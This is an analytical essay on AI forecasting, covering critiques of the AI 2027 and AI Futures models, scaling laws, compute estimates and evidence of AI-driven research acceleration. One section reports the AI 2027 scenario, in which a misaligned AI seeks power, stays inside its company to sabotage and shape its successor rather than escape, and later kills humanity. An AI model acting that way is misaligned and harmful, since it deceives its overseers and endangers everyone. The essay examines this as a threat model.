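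In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes under the name titotal published a long critique of the model, pointing out, among other things, that the starting time horizon doesn't affect the date when the horizon becomes infinite. An AI that could manage only 15 nanoseconds of work would reach an infinite horizon on the same day as one that could manage 15 minutes. The date depends only on the length of the first doubling and the 10% by which each later doubling shortens, and nobody had measured the 10%. Lifland told AXRP that the team chose it because it "seems roughly reasonable", and at first they gave it no range of uncertainty. If each doubling took 5% less time than the last, the 45 months would become 90, and at 1% they would become more than 37 years.

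The past data can't determine the right figure. titotal fitted two different accelerating curves to METR's eleven data points about equally well. By 2030, one curve reaches an infinite time horizon and the other reaches a few months. Nordhaus's and Weitzman's formulas for climate damage have the same problem, since they agree at 2 °C but differ enormously at 6 °C.

titotal also found errors in how the forecasters had built the model. Run backwards, it implied that AI progress was already 66% faster than in 2022, although Jurkovic had estimated that AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by only 3 to 30%. For their second and more elaborate method, the forecasters had fitted a curve to scores on a test of AI research tasks, but the simulation didn't use it. They had entered their own estimates of the date instead. A graph on the website, which two of the authors shared as if it showed the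 model's prediction, had not come from the model at all.

### The authors' reply

In *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, the AI Futures Project agreed that the code contained a bug, which had made the median date nine months earlier. It paid titotal $500. It also made corrections prompted by another critic and a few of its own. With Lifland's settings, the median for a superhuman coder moved from August 2027 to November 2029, and the chance of one by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

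The forecasters stood by the accelerating curve for two reasons. First, the time horizon compares AI with people, so an AI that beats people at coding tasks of every length has an infinite one. Steady doubling never reaches infinity, so if such an AI is possible, the doublings must speed up at some point. Second, long tasks draw on the same few skills, such as planning, dividing up the work and noticing mistakes. An AI that can do a task lasting a thousand years may therefore need to learn very little to do one lasting two thousand, whereas going from one minute to two may require a lot of new specialised knowledge.

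The argument from infinity is sound, but it doesn't establish when the curve bends, and a bend in 2053 would satisfy it as well as one in 2027. The argument from skills does bear on the timing, but only through intuition. Lifland first estimated how hard various jumps would be, then worked out what his answers implied. He got a saving of about 7% per doubling when he compared hours with weeks, and about 30% when he compared weeks with years. titotal has the opposite intuition, arguing that an amateur following tutorials can often do a week's programming, while a year-long project needs somebody with long experience, and that AI systems have far fewer examples of such projects to learn from.

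The forecasters' better answer about the 15 nanoseconds was that the doubling time depends on the AI's level of ability, so a much weaker AI would be further back on the curve, where doublings take longer. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, an AI with a horizon of 15 nanoseconds would need about 16 years for its next doubling and about 160 years to reach an infinite horizon. This removes the absurd result, but the forecast still depends on a percentage that the forecasters chose.

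### The AI Futures Model, step by step

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced its earlier timeline and takeoff models with a single one, described in *AI Futures Model* (2025). Its main driver is effective compute, which is training computation multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. A company with ten times as many chips, and algorithms that need a third of the computation for the same result, has 30 times the effective compute. The time horizon in the model rises with effective compute rather than with time, so progress slows if investment in chips slows.

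The first stage ends with an "automated coder", an AI that could replace a leading company's entire programming staff while using 5% of the company's computing power. This is a less demanding milestone than the old "superhuman coder". The forecast extends the trend in time horizons to an estimate of the horizon an automated coder would need, then calculates the effective compute required to reach it.

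In the second stage, AI takes over the rest of the research. Programmers set up experiments, but somebody still has to choose which ones are worth running and work out what the results mean, an ability called research taste. Faster coding can't speed up research indefinitely, because experiments need chips and the company has only so many. Lifland recalled that in the model even unlimited coding labour makes research only about 15 times faster. Better taste gets more out of every experiment, so chip shortages limit the gains from taste less than the gains from coding. The stage ends when AI matches the taste of the best human researcher.

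After that AI improves itself, in a loop:

1. AI with better research taste produces more useful research from the same chips.
2. That research adds to everything the company has learned so far.
3. The company uses what it has learned to make its software more efficient.
4. More efficient software means more effective compute, and so an AI with still better taste.

The loop speeds up if research productivity grows faster than the work needed for further gains, and slows down if it grows more slowly. With the median settings, a tenfold gain in software efficiency makes research about 1.8 times as productive. But the company must multiply its accumulated research by about 2.1 to achieve the next tenfold gain, because it has already made the easier discoveries. Each doubling of research speed therefore takes about 20% longer than the one before. If productivity grew faster than the work needed,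 each doubling would be shorter than the last and the whole series would fit into a limited time, as it does with the time horizon. In the old takeoff model, each doubling took about 70% as long as the one before, so an endless series would take a little over three times as long as the first doubling.

Taste alone makes the doublings speed up in 38% of the new model's simulations, and in 17% the speed-up is at least as sharp as in the old model. Even when the doublings slow down, progress continues because the company keeps buying chips. The new model also assumes that intelligence has a limit, so self-improvement eventually levels off. It defines superintelligence as AI that outperforms the best human by twice as much as the best human outperforms the median professional, across nearly all cognitive tasks. In the simulations, getting from the end of the second stage to superintelligence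 takes from a few months to many years.

### Which inputs are data

By the authors' own account, evidence supports only some of the values in the model and "the rest are intuitive guesses". The inputs that matter most have these origins:

| Input | Where the value comes from |
|---|---|
| Time horizons so far | METR's tests |
| Computing power and research staff | Past estimates, extended by the authors' own projections |
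| Time horizon needed to automate coding | Guess |
| How much easier each doubling becomes | Mostly intuition, with some weight on the past trend |
| Gap in taste between a typical and a top researcher | Mostly surveys of people's opinions |
| How fast AI crosses that gap | AI's past progress in other skills, applied by analogy |
| How fast discoveries become harder | Fit to the history of AI progress since the early 2010s |

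Climate scientists can check an uncertain cloud formula against satellite observations or a much finer simulation. AI 2027 had no similar check for research taste. Lifland told AXRP that hardly anybody had publicly studied how quickly AI acquires research taste, though he considers that rate the most important number for judging how fast a takeoff would be. By August 2026, early results from one evaluation had persuaded him to raise his estimate slightly.

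Kokotajlo calculated how much one of these choices matters. With his settings, the model's forecast date for automated coding was 2029. When he assumed steady rather than accelerating growth in the time horizon and changed nothing else, the date moved to 2034.

### Why the dates keep moving

The new model put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one. The five-year figure compares the accelerating versions of both models, using Lifland's median settings and the old superhuman-coder milestone, whose date moved from January 2027 to December 2031. The forecasters attribute about two of those years to a smaller boost from AI before it can fully automate coding, and about one each to slower growth in chips and staff, the limited supply of chips for experiments, and revised estimates of other inputs. They write that revising the model changed their views more than new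 evidence did.

Part of the two-year correction came from an unnoticed assumption. In the old model, if AI doubled the speed of research, software kept improving twice as fast forever. But faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner. The timeline model published with *AI 2027* left this effect out, although the main text explains that if human researchers would have reached the limits of an idea in five to ten years, AI working 100 times faster would reach them in a few weeks.

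This mistake in the equations is an example of structural uncertainty. The forecasters had run the old model many times with randomly drawn inputs, but every run contained the same mistake, so the spread of results did not reveal it. Rasmussen's reactor study used random draws in the same way, and its reviewers also thought the resulting range was too narrow.

Lifland and Kokotajlo know that their model may contain further errors, and they adjust its results by judgement. In December 2025 Lifland's version gave late 2030 as the median date for an automated coder, and he moved it to mid-2032 to allow for unknown mistakes and possible shortages of training data. He raised the chance that superintelligence would follow within three years from 43% to 60%, because the model leaves out AI that designs chips or builds factories. Kokotajlo kept the model's median but widened the range on both sides,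 and he mentioned private information that pointed to earlier dates. These adjustments may well improve the forecasts, and Lifland had been right to move the first model's date later. But they also make the forecasts harder to inspect. Cowen wanted models so that others could argue about the assumptions, and outsiders can't examine private information.

In 2026 the dates moved earlier again. The group's August update added two ways of estimating when AI will automate coding, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers' work. For the simplest version of the uplift method, Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2, although its measurement is disputed, and assumed that the part above 1 doubles every five months. He expected an automated coder to arrive at an uplift of 20. The part above 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which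 takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, and gives a date in the spring of 2028. That date would be five months later if uplift today is only 1.5, or 21 months later if the doubling time is ten months.

Kokotajlo became somewhat more confident because all three of his methods gave nearly the same date. This agreement is rather weak evidence, because he chose the inputs for all three methods himself. The authors say they tried not to look at the results while choosing, but concede they may have been unconsciously biased towards the answers they already believed. Agreement between methods did help to narrow the range for climate sensitivity, but there the evidence came from clouds, thermometer records and ice ages, which are likely to be wrong in different ways.

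### From forecast to projection

In the same update, the group changed what its dates mean. The dates now assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government stepping in to slow it down. The group admitted that it had not been clear about this before. Its documentation implied that the forecasts allowed for political and other non-technical delays, but some members had explicitly assumed there would be none.

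The result is now a projection, like those in climate science, with no estimate of how likely development is to go that fast. But the ScenarioMIP group offers seven emissions paths, from rapid cuts to the repeal of climate policy, while the AI Futures Project's headline dates describe only the fastest path. A newspaper could easily leave out the condition that development is that fast and report the AI Futures Project's median as the year the project expects AI to automate coding, just as hundreds of papers dropped "high-emission" from the description of RCP8.5.

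The path is also less definite than a path of emissions. Climate modellers are given a figure for each gas in each year, whereas the AI Futures Project still has to predict how much investors will spend, how many chips factories can make and how many researchers companies can hire, so its projection is still partly a forecast. A further change in August may help, because the model now explicitly simulates the training of the leading AI system. The project can use this to estimate what would happen if governments restricted the computing power available for that training.

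War could also slow AI development, particularly a war in Taiwan, where factories make most of the world's advanced chips. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* accepts that a model can reasonably leave out such shocks, but argues that forecasters should disclose the omission and, if the chances are significant, estimate them. The August wording makes the omission clearer but doesn't include such an estimate.

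### Two related models

Tom Davidson's takeoff model and GATE, a model by the research group Epoch AI, used the same basic loop before *AI 2027*. Both divide AI research into many tasks and let AI perform more of them as effective compute grows. This automation speeds up software improvements, and better software and more chips increase effective compute. Both models also assume that each further improvement takes more research than the last.

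Davidson's model and Epoch AI's GATE differ from the AI Futures Model mainly in how they decide when AI has become capable enough. Both start with the amount of computation needed to train something comparable to a human brain, as Ajeya Cotra did in a 2020 report with a median date of 2050. The AI Futures Project extrapolates what AI systems can do, which it considers better evidence than a comparison with the brain. With his original settings, Davidson's model reached artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do almost everything people can, in 2040. Computing power and algorithms then improved faster than he had expected, and with newer figures the same model gives a date about a decade earlier, in the late 2020s or early 2030s. GATE's median settings give 2034. The AI Futures Project changed its equations as well as its forecast, which moved to a date several years later.

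Epoch AI describes GATE as an integrated assessment model, a type of model borrowed from climate economics. GATE links investment in computing to automation, and automation to economic growth. A richer economy can then invest more in computing, so GATE calculates part of the investment that drives automation. Integrated assessment models that estimate the costs of climate change, such as Nordhaus's DICE, also contain a damage function, which converts warming into economic losses. GATE has no equivalent function that converts greater AI capability into a catastrophe.

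### Where the calculation stops

The AI Futures Model has no such function either. It calculates when AI could automate coding, when it could automate research and when it could become superintelligent. The model stops there, and only the story covers what the superintelligence then does.

Lifland told AXRP that the team wrote that part by standing at a whiteboard and asking what the AI would want at each point in the plot. They made the AI misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its makers did not intend, probably because most of the team already expected that. Lifland said he was "generally confused about the chance that alignment would go well". The team listed several possibilities for the AI's eventual goals and chose one in which it comes to value, for their own sake, things that are useful for almost any purpose, such as power and resources. Lifland recalled giving that outcome a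 chance of perhaps 10 or 20%.

Lifland thinks it less than 50% likely that a misaligned AI that took control would kill everyone, since keeping people alive would take very little of its resources. He said that many of his co-authors put the chance close to 50% when they wrote the scenario. In the story, more than two years pass between the arrival of superintelligence and the killings, while the AI builds enough robots and factories to survive without people. Lifland did not think the team had given much thought to the exact length of that delay.

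Other parts of the plot are more carefully reasoned. For example, the misaligned AI stays inside OpenBrain, where it can help design its successor and advise people who increasingly depend on it. If it escaped, it would find few chips and might be caught. This is a good reason to watch for sabotage within companies as well as for escapes, but the argument is stronger if one company is far ahead, as OpenBrain is. The team gave OpenBrain that lead in early 2024, when OpenAI seemed to be ahead, and Lifland now expects a closer race.

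AI 2027 describes one path through what engineers call an event tree, but gives no probabilities for the branches. A path like this quickly becomes unlikely as details are added. If a story has ten independent details and each is 80% likely, the chance that all ten come true is about 11%. Catastrophe could still be likely, because other paths may lead to it, just as a reactor core can melt without a broken pipe. To estimate the total probability of catastrophe, AI 2027 would have to include those other paths and the probabilities of their branches.

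Lifland imagines a simulation that would track the goals an AI might have, how strongly training favours each one, and whether tests catch the bad ones. He has made a very simple version in which the chance of success depends on how much computing power a company devotes to alignment and how well its leaders make decisions. He doubts that a more elaborate version would be very useful yet, because it would need a reliable estimate, which nobody has, of whether a given kind of training produces bad goals.

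### The case for writing scenarios

AI 2027 compares itself to war games about an invasion of Taiwan. Officers can't predict how such a war would go, but playing it through leaves them better prepared. When critics say the models are too weak to guide decisions, its authors reply that "vibes+modeling is better than just vibes alone". Lifland gives the example of someone deciding whether to go to law school, which costs a lot at first and pays off over a career. That person has to assume something about when AI might change the profession, and ignoring the question amounts to assuming the change is far away.

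titotal recommends plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty about AI. The authors agree, but point out that such advice is hard to follow without some idea of how likely the various outcomes are. They are right that a rough estimate beats a hidden assumption. titotal's complaint was partly about presentation, though, and there it has more force. Charts from a simulation can make a guess look like a measurement, and a gripping story will reach many people who never open the supplements. Lifland acknowledged that many readers fixed on the year 2027, and said the title had contributed to this.

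Writing out the details can also reveal problems that a single probability would hide. The AI 2027 team tried to write an ending in which companies slow down for long enough to be confident their AI is safe. They couldn't find a version in which the United States and China behaved believably, so they settled for a pause of a few months and a good deal of luck. They took this as a sign of how hard a long pause would be to arrange. It is some evidence of that, but it may also reflect the limits of what a few writers could imagine.

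A detailed story also has to include some surprises. If there is a 3% chance each month of some extraordinary event, the chance of at least one over two years is about 52%, but an author who always writes down the most likely thing will include none. Lifland thinks *AI 2027* probably contained too few surprises. However, any particular surprise an author includes is improbable, and critics can fairly say so.

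The AI 2027 team hoped that others would respond with rival scenarios and ran a contest, but Lifland was disappointed by the results. A wider set would help, because readers can easily mistake a single scenario for a prediction. The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* presents five, ranging from a new AI winter, in which progress stalls, to an intelligence explosion, so that officials can check whether a policy would work in all of them. This is closer to how climate researchers use emissions scenarios. It has the same drawback, since an official with a limited budget still doesn't know which future to spend the most money preparing for.

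The AI Futures Project calls its next scenario, *AI 2040*, "a recommendation, not a prediction". In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Like the lowest of the new climate scenarios, *AI 2040* starts from a desired outcome and works out what people would have to do to reach it.

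## Are the causes of AI progress measured, and does any law link them to capability?

Scientists know the average concentration of carbon dioxide in the air to about one part in a thousand. Nobody outside the AI companies knows the causes of AI progress nearly that precisely, although some would be easy to measure. A company that trains a model knows how many chips it used and for how long, but it usually keeps these figures secret, so forecasters have to estimate them.

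Forecasts of AI progress depend on four drivers: the computation used for training, the efficiency of the algorithms, the work of human researchers, and the extra research that AI makes possible. Even with perfect figures for all four, a forecaster would still need a rule relating them to what AI systems can do. Researchers have a fairly reliable rule for how well a model will predict text, but none as reliable for how well it will do a job.

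### Training computation

Researchers measure training computation in operations, each a single addition or multiplication. An outsider can estimate the total from the number of chips, their speed, the length of the training run and the share of that time the chips spend on useful work. If the company discloses the model's size and the amount of text it trained on, the outsider can use a simpler method and multiply the two, then multiply the result by six. The leading companies now rarely disclose either figure, so outsiders base their estimates on reports about data centres and on the price and speed of the finished model.

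Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that public estimates had typically overstated the computation used to train Claude models released in 2026. He said most of these models, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. A forum post, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), adds that this figure includes the later stages of training. Another reader replied that the largest Claude models could still have used more, since Kaplan wrote only "most".

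An error in estimated computation also distorts estimates of algorithmic progress. Suppose a company's new model is as capable as one built with older methods and 100 times the computation of its previous model. If outsiders believe the company used ten times as much computation as before, they will attribute the remaining factor of ten to better algorithms. If it used only three times as much, the algorithms actually improved about 33-fold. Scientists face the same difficulty when they estimate climate sensitivity from past warming, because aerosols are poorly measured.

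The division matters because forecasters expect a shortage of chips to slow AI progress at some point. If algorithms account for more of the past gains than they thought, a shortage might slow progress less. backslashN similarly feared that if developers can build frontier models with fairly small clusters of chips, governments could not control AI by monitoring large ones.

### Better algorithms and better data

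Epoch AI estimates algorithmic progress by combining the trend in AI capabilities with data on training computation, then statistically separating the improvement due to extra computation from the improvement due to better software. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) made an estimate of this kind and put the gain in efficiency at about sixfold a year. This method depends on the computation figures that Kaplan says are too high. An overestimate by a constant factor would not affect the estimated growth rate, but one that grew over time would make algorithmic progress look slower than it was.

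A direct experiment produced a much lower figure. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) took a published recipe for building a model and a public collection of training text from each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained models on different combinations of the two and compared them on ten fairly easy tests. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over the period, and better model design made it 3.7 times as efficient. Multiplied together, these gains are about 44-fold, or a little under twofold a year. A sixfold annual gain would have compounded to roughly 47,000-fold over the same six years.

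The two results conflict less than they appear to. Patel and Han used at most 10¹⁹ operations, ten million times fewer than 10²⁶, and many improvements help large models more than small ones. Tom Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers for "mixture of experts", a design in which only part of the model works on each piece of text. In his example, the design might raise efficiency by a factor of 1.1 at 10²⁰ operations and 4 at 10²⁵. Patel and Han also studied only public methods and only the first stage of training, so they could not have measured all of the companies' gains.

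Because of this dependence on scale, no single number describes algorithmic progress. Davidson guesses that companies measure it every few months, at close to the scale they use, which would make the distortion small. He asks them to publish the data so that others can check.

Patel and Han's result is also a problem for the AI Futures Model, which has no separate input for the supply of good data. Its developers at the AI Futures Project say it implicitly assumes that data improve in proportion to algorithms. If better data produced more than three times the gain of better model design, a shortage of good data could matter as much as a shortage of chips.

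### Scaling laws

AI's closest equivalent to a law of physics concerns pretraining, the first stage of building a language model. Developers train the model on an enormous amount of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) illustrates how these predictions are scored, using the sentence "I really like chocolate". The score is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigns to "chocolate" after the first three words, so a probability of 50% scores 0.69 and a probability of 10% scores 2.3. The average score over a long text is the pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, and a lower loss means better prediction.

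In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues, then working with OpenAI, reported that loss falls in a smooth curve as models, training data and computation grow. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind refined this in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). After training more than 400 models, they fitted this formula:

loss = E + A / Nᵅ + B / Dᵝ

N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of tokens in the training text. E is the lowest prediction error any model can reach, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The fitted values were E = 1.69, A = 406, B = 411, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. The table shows the formula's predictions when a developer repeatedly multiplies computation by ten and splits each increase evenly between a bigger model and more text.

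| Operations | Parameters | Tokens | Predicted loss | Loss above the floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 10²³ | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.94 | 0.25 |
| 6 × 10²⁴ | 220 billion | 4.4 trillion | 1.86 | 0.17 |
| 6 × 10²⁵ | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 1.81 | 0.12 |

Each tenfold increase in computation removes about 29% of the loss above the floor, so the absolute improvement keeps shrinking. Developers use such curves to plan expensive training runs. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation. The prediction succeeded over a much wider range than the one in which Nordhaus could check his formula for climate damage.

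But the formula is fitted to experiments and lacks the kind of support that laboratory physics gives the formula for carbon dioxide's forcing. Theorists have suggested why loss might follow this kind of curve, though researchers still get the exponents by training models and fitting a line to the results.

The fitted values have also changed. The 2020 paper implied that a developer with ten times the computation should make the model 5.5 times bigger and use only 1.8 times as much text. The DeepMind team found it better to multiply both by about 3.2. In 2024 researchers at Epoch AI reconstructed the DeepMind data from a graph and fitted the same formula again. They got a floor of 1.82 instead of 1.69 and a β of 0.37 instead of 0.28. New algorithms or better data can shift the curve further, and the formula doesn't predict when.

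### The break of 2026

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the losses of 13 of the company's models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same sample of OpenAI's code, which the models had not trained on. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a later model that began to produce major results in mathematics. At these losses, the typical probability that the models assigned to the correct next token rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%.

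Most of that improvement came in a few months. Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two connected straight lines to the data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. The ratio depends on how one fits the lines, and METR's range is four to ten, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

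The break greatly shortens extrapolated timelines. Loss takes eleven months to fall from 0.90 to 0.76 at the new rate, compared with more than six years at the old one. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70. A model starting from 0.76 would reach 0.70 in less than five months at the new rate, compared with just under three years at the old one.

Standard scaling laws would have led a forecaster to expect a slowdown instead. If compute grows by a constant factor each year, the loss above the floor shrinks by a constant percentage, so it falls by less each year. Even ignoring that effect, making the loss fall seven times as fast would require raising compute's annual growth factor to the seventh power. A company that had been tripling its effective compute every year would have to start multiplying it by about 2,200 annually.

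No company did that, but OpenAI's earlier progress may have been unusually slow. *gw's Shortform* (2026), a forum post, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then caught up. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model released around March 2026 as the result of two years of research. If effective compute for pretraining had grown by only 30% a year during the stall, a fall seven times as fast would require growth of about sixfold a year, which is quite ordinary. gw calls this explanation "the null hypothesis to beat" and thinks METR should have included it.

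Anthropic's record gives this view some support. Its loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. According to Techkoll, METR suggested this was partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was fairly flat. A company that is catching up should also slow down once it has used up its backlog of ideas. Pachocki thinks progress could speed up instead, and that AI could conceivably bring a great many advances in pretraining as soon as 2027.

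The data may also exaggerate the break. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact, and that OpenAI admits the test sample is small. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so if OpenAI did not correct for the change, the chart understates progress made around 2024. That could make the earlier line too flat, but it wouldn't explain the steep fall in 2026.

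### Predicting text and doing a task

A model that predicts text better will usually be more capable, but loss is a poor guide to how much more. After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for solving problems or behaving as they want. This later training can greatly improve a model without changing its pretraining loss. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reproduces some of the examples that Kaplan gave, scored on Anthropic's index of capabilities:

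| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 was the best of these models at predicting text, but it scored below both o1 and o3. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of o3's gain over GPT-4o to reinforcement learning. Vladimir Ivanov tested the pattern on models that anyone can download in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*. Among models with the same loss, capability scores still rose 52% as fast as the scores of the best downloadable models overall, with a range from 35% to 75%. So about half of the progress didn't show up in loss, although Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading companies' models.

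Developers could even make loss worse on purpose. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. Its loss would be infinite because it would give zero probability to every word containing a Z. They also think today's pretrained models may already be good enough for further training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. If so, even a perfect forecast of loss would not predict the event that matters most in their scenarios.

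Indices of capability come closer to what forecasters want. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many tests into a single score. According to Epoch AI, the best score began rising 90% faster in April 2024, and growth in METR's time horizons sped up by 40% that October, around the time companies introduced models that reason at length before answering. OpenAI's loss was nearly flat then. In early 2026 OpenAI's loss began to fall steeply, but Techkoll reports that neither Epoch's index nor METR's showed a matching acceleration. Researchers at METR hypothesize that models also differ in how well they use long outputs, and that this can raise test scores when loss hardly changes. A forecaster who used loss to predict capability would have missed the acceleration of 2024 and expected one in 2026 that the indices did not show.

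Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, explains a problem with the indices by comparing them with temperature. A rise of one degree Celsius is the same amount of heating wherever it starts, but nobody has a scale on which one point always means the same improvement in AI. Progress can therefore look steady or accelerating depending on how the scale is built. Two indices can also disagree because they contain different tests. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, guesses that Anthropic's index includes more programming and independent work, while Epoch's gives more weight to difficult mathematics.

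Analysts can reduce this problem by testing which curve best predicts results they have held back. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) did this for four measures and found strong evidence of acceleration in three, which makes the acceleration less likely to be an accident of curve-fitting. Lewis's objection still applies, because a curve can accurately predict future scores on a badly constructed scale.

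Time horizons are at least measured in hours, a unit people understand. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that METR's horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. It had been about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. If the trend continued, the horizon would pass 2,000 hours, or one working year, after a little over six more doublings, which would take about 22 months.

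That projection is fairly robust to measurement errors. METR treats the time people take on each task as exactly known, even when only a few people tried it or nobody succeeded. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) accounted for uncertainty in these times and found that doubling times changed by less than 10%, although a systematic error could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That factor equals about 1.2 doublings, so at the current pace it would move the projected date by about four months. The analysis could not test whether METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, a bias that could change the doubling time.

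William Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found a different weakness. Tasks that take people from 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Raising a system's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although each is a tenfold increase. A period of rapid doublings may mean only that AI systems were moving through the 2-to-30-minute range.

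The tasks also leave out much of what a job involves. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Even in programming, passing an automatic test is easier than doing acceptable work. METR's *Notes* include a March 2026 study in which project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed a standard test. Models are improving at these harder-to-score tasks too, but METR has no comparable trend line for them.

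### Researchers and the AI that helps them

A company can easily count its researchers, but that number becomes a worse measure of how much research gets done as AI does more of the work. Counting the researchers' output doesn't solve this. Anthropic reported that its typical engineer contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and warned that this was "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". In the next quarter the figure passed 45 times, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). It is hard to believe that engineers became over five times as productive in three months. When code becomes easier to write, people also write code that wouldn't have been worth the effort before.

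Anthropic and Google DeepMind gave very different accounts of AI's contribution to their research in autumn 2026. In September, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models. In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant acceleration in its own progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the company's internal capability index had risen steadily, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Google DeepMind attributed its newest model's unusually high score to more computation and investment.

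The companies were partly measuring different things. AI can do a large share of the work without speeding up the whole if the remaining human decisions or the supply of chips limit the overall speed. But the companies also seem to disagree about the pace. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined Anthropic's internal data. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's finding that Anthropic's capabilities were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration.

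METR had much better access than other outsiders, but readers can't check its reasoning because Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential information, removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. METR says much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Some of the remaining data come from unreleased models. Mowshowitz notes that, with data from only the public models, one could still argue that there was a single jump with the Mythos model and no lasting change in pace.

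*nostalgebraist's Shortform* offers a rival explanation, that Anthropic's models may have started improving faster in late 2025 because Anthropic adopted large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning later than OpenAI did. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when OpenAI introduced the technique, and nobody credited AI research assistants. Anthropic's models show a similar change in late 2025 but none in 2024. The explanation fits this timing, and it would also account for the lack of a similar change at Google DeepMind if Google DeepMind adopted the technique more gradually. It doesn't rule out a contribution from AI. The public data can't settle the matter, though METR's non-public evidence may.

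Google DeepMind's position has since become less clear. Its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said in an interview that using AI to help build its successors was a major factor in the lab's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, November 2026).

A forecast depends mainly on whether this feedback can keep accelerating. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, asks whether it could do so even with a fixed supply of chips. METR's finding made him moderately more inclined to think it could. But Anthropic was also adding computation while its pace doubled, so the doubling doesn't show how strong the feedback would be without that addition.

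### How long until coding is automated?

The effect of these uncertainties is easiest to see in Kokotajlo's simple forecast, in which the part of coding uplift above 1 doubles every five months until uplift reaches 20. The waiting time is therefore

months = 5 × log₂ (19 / (uplift today − 1))

If uplift is 4 today, the remaining factor is 19 / 3, or about 6.3, which takes 2.7 doublings. The table also gives results for two other doubling times.

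| Uplift today | Months, doubling every 3.5 | Months, doubling every 5 | Months, doubling every 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9 | 13 | 27 |
| 2 | 15 | 21 | 42 |
| 1.2 | 23 | 33 | 66 |
| 1.04 | 31 | 44 | 89 |

Counting from August 2026, when the AI Futures Project published the method, the dates in the middle column run from September 2027 to April 2030. The range is narrow because each halving of the part of uplift above 1 delays the date by only one doubling time, and that part is 75 times larger in the first row than in the last. Changing the endpoint has a smaller effect than changing the starting point. The project's full model implies an uplift of 32 at the same milestone, which would add three or four months.

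All four starting values come from published estimates or from Kokotajlo's own judgement. The lowest two come from METR's trial with late-2025 tools. The trial found an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, which is probably an underestimate because keen AI users avoided taking part. METR (2026) concluded in February that newer models speed developers up materially, but that its trial method had become unreliable.

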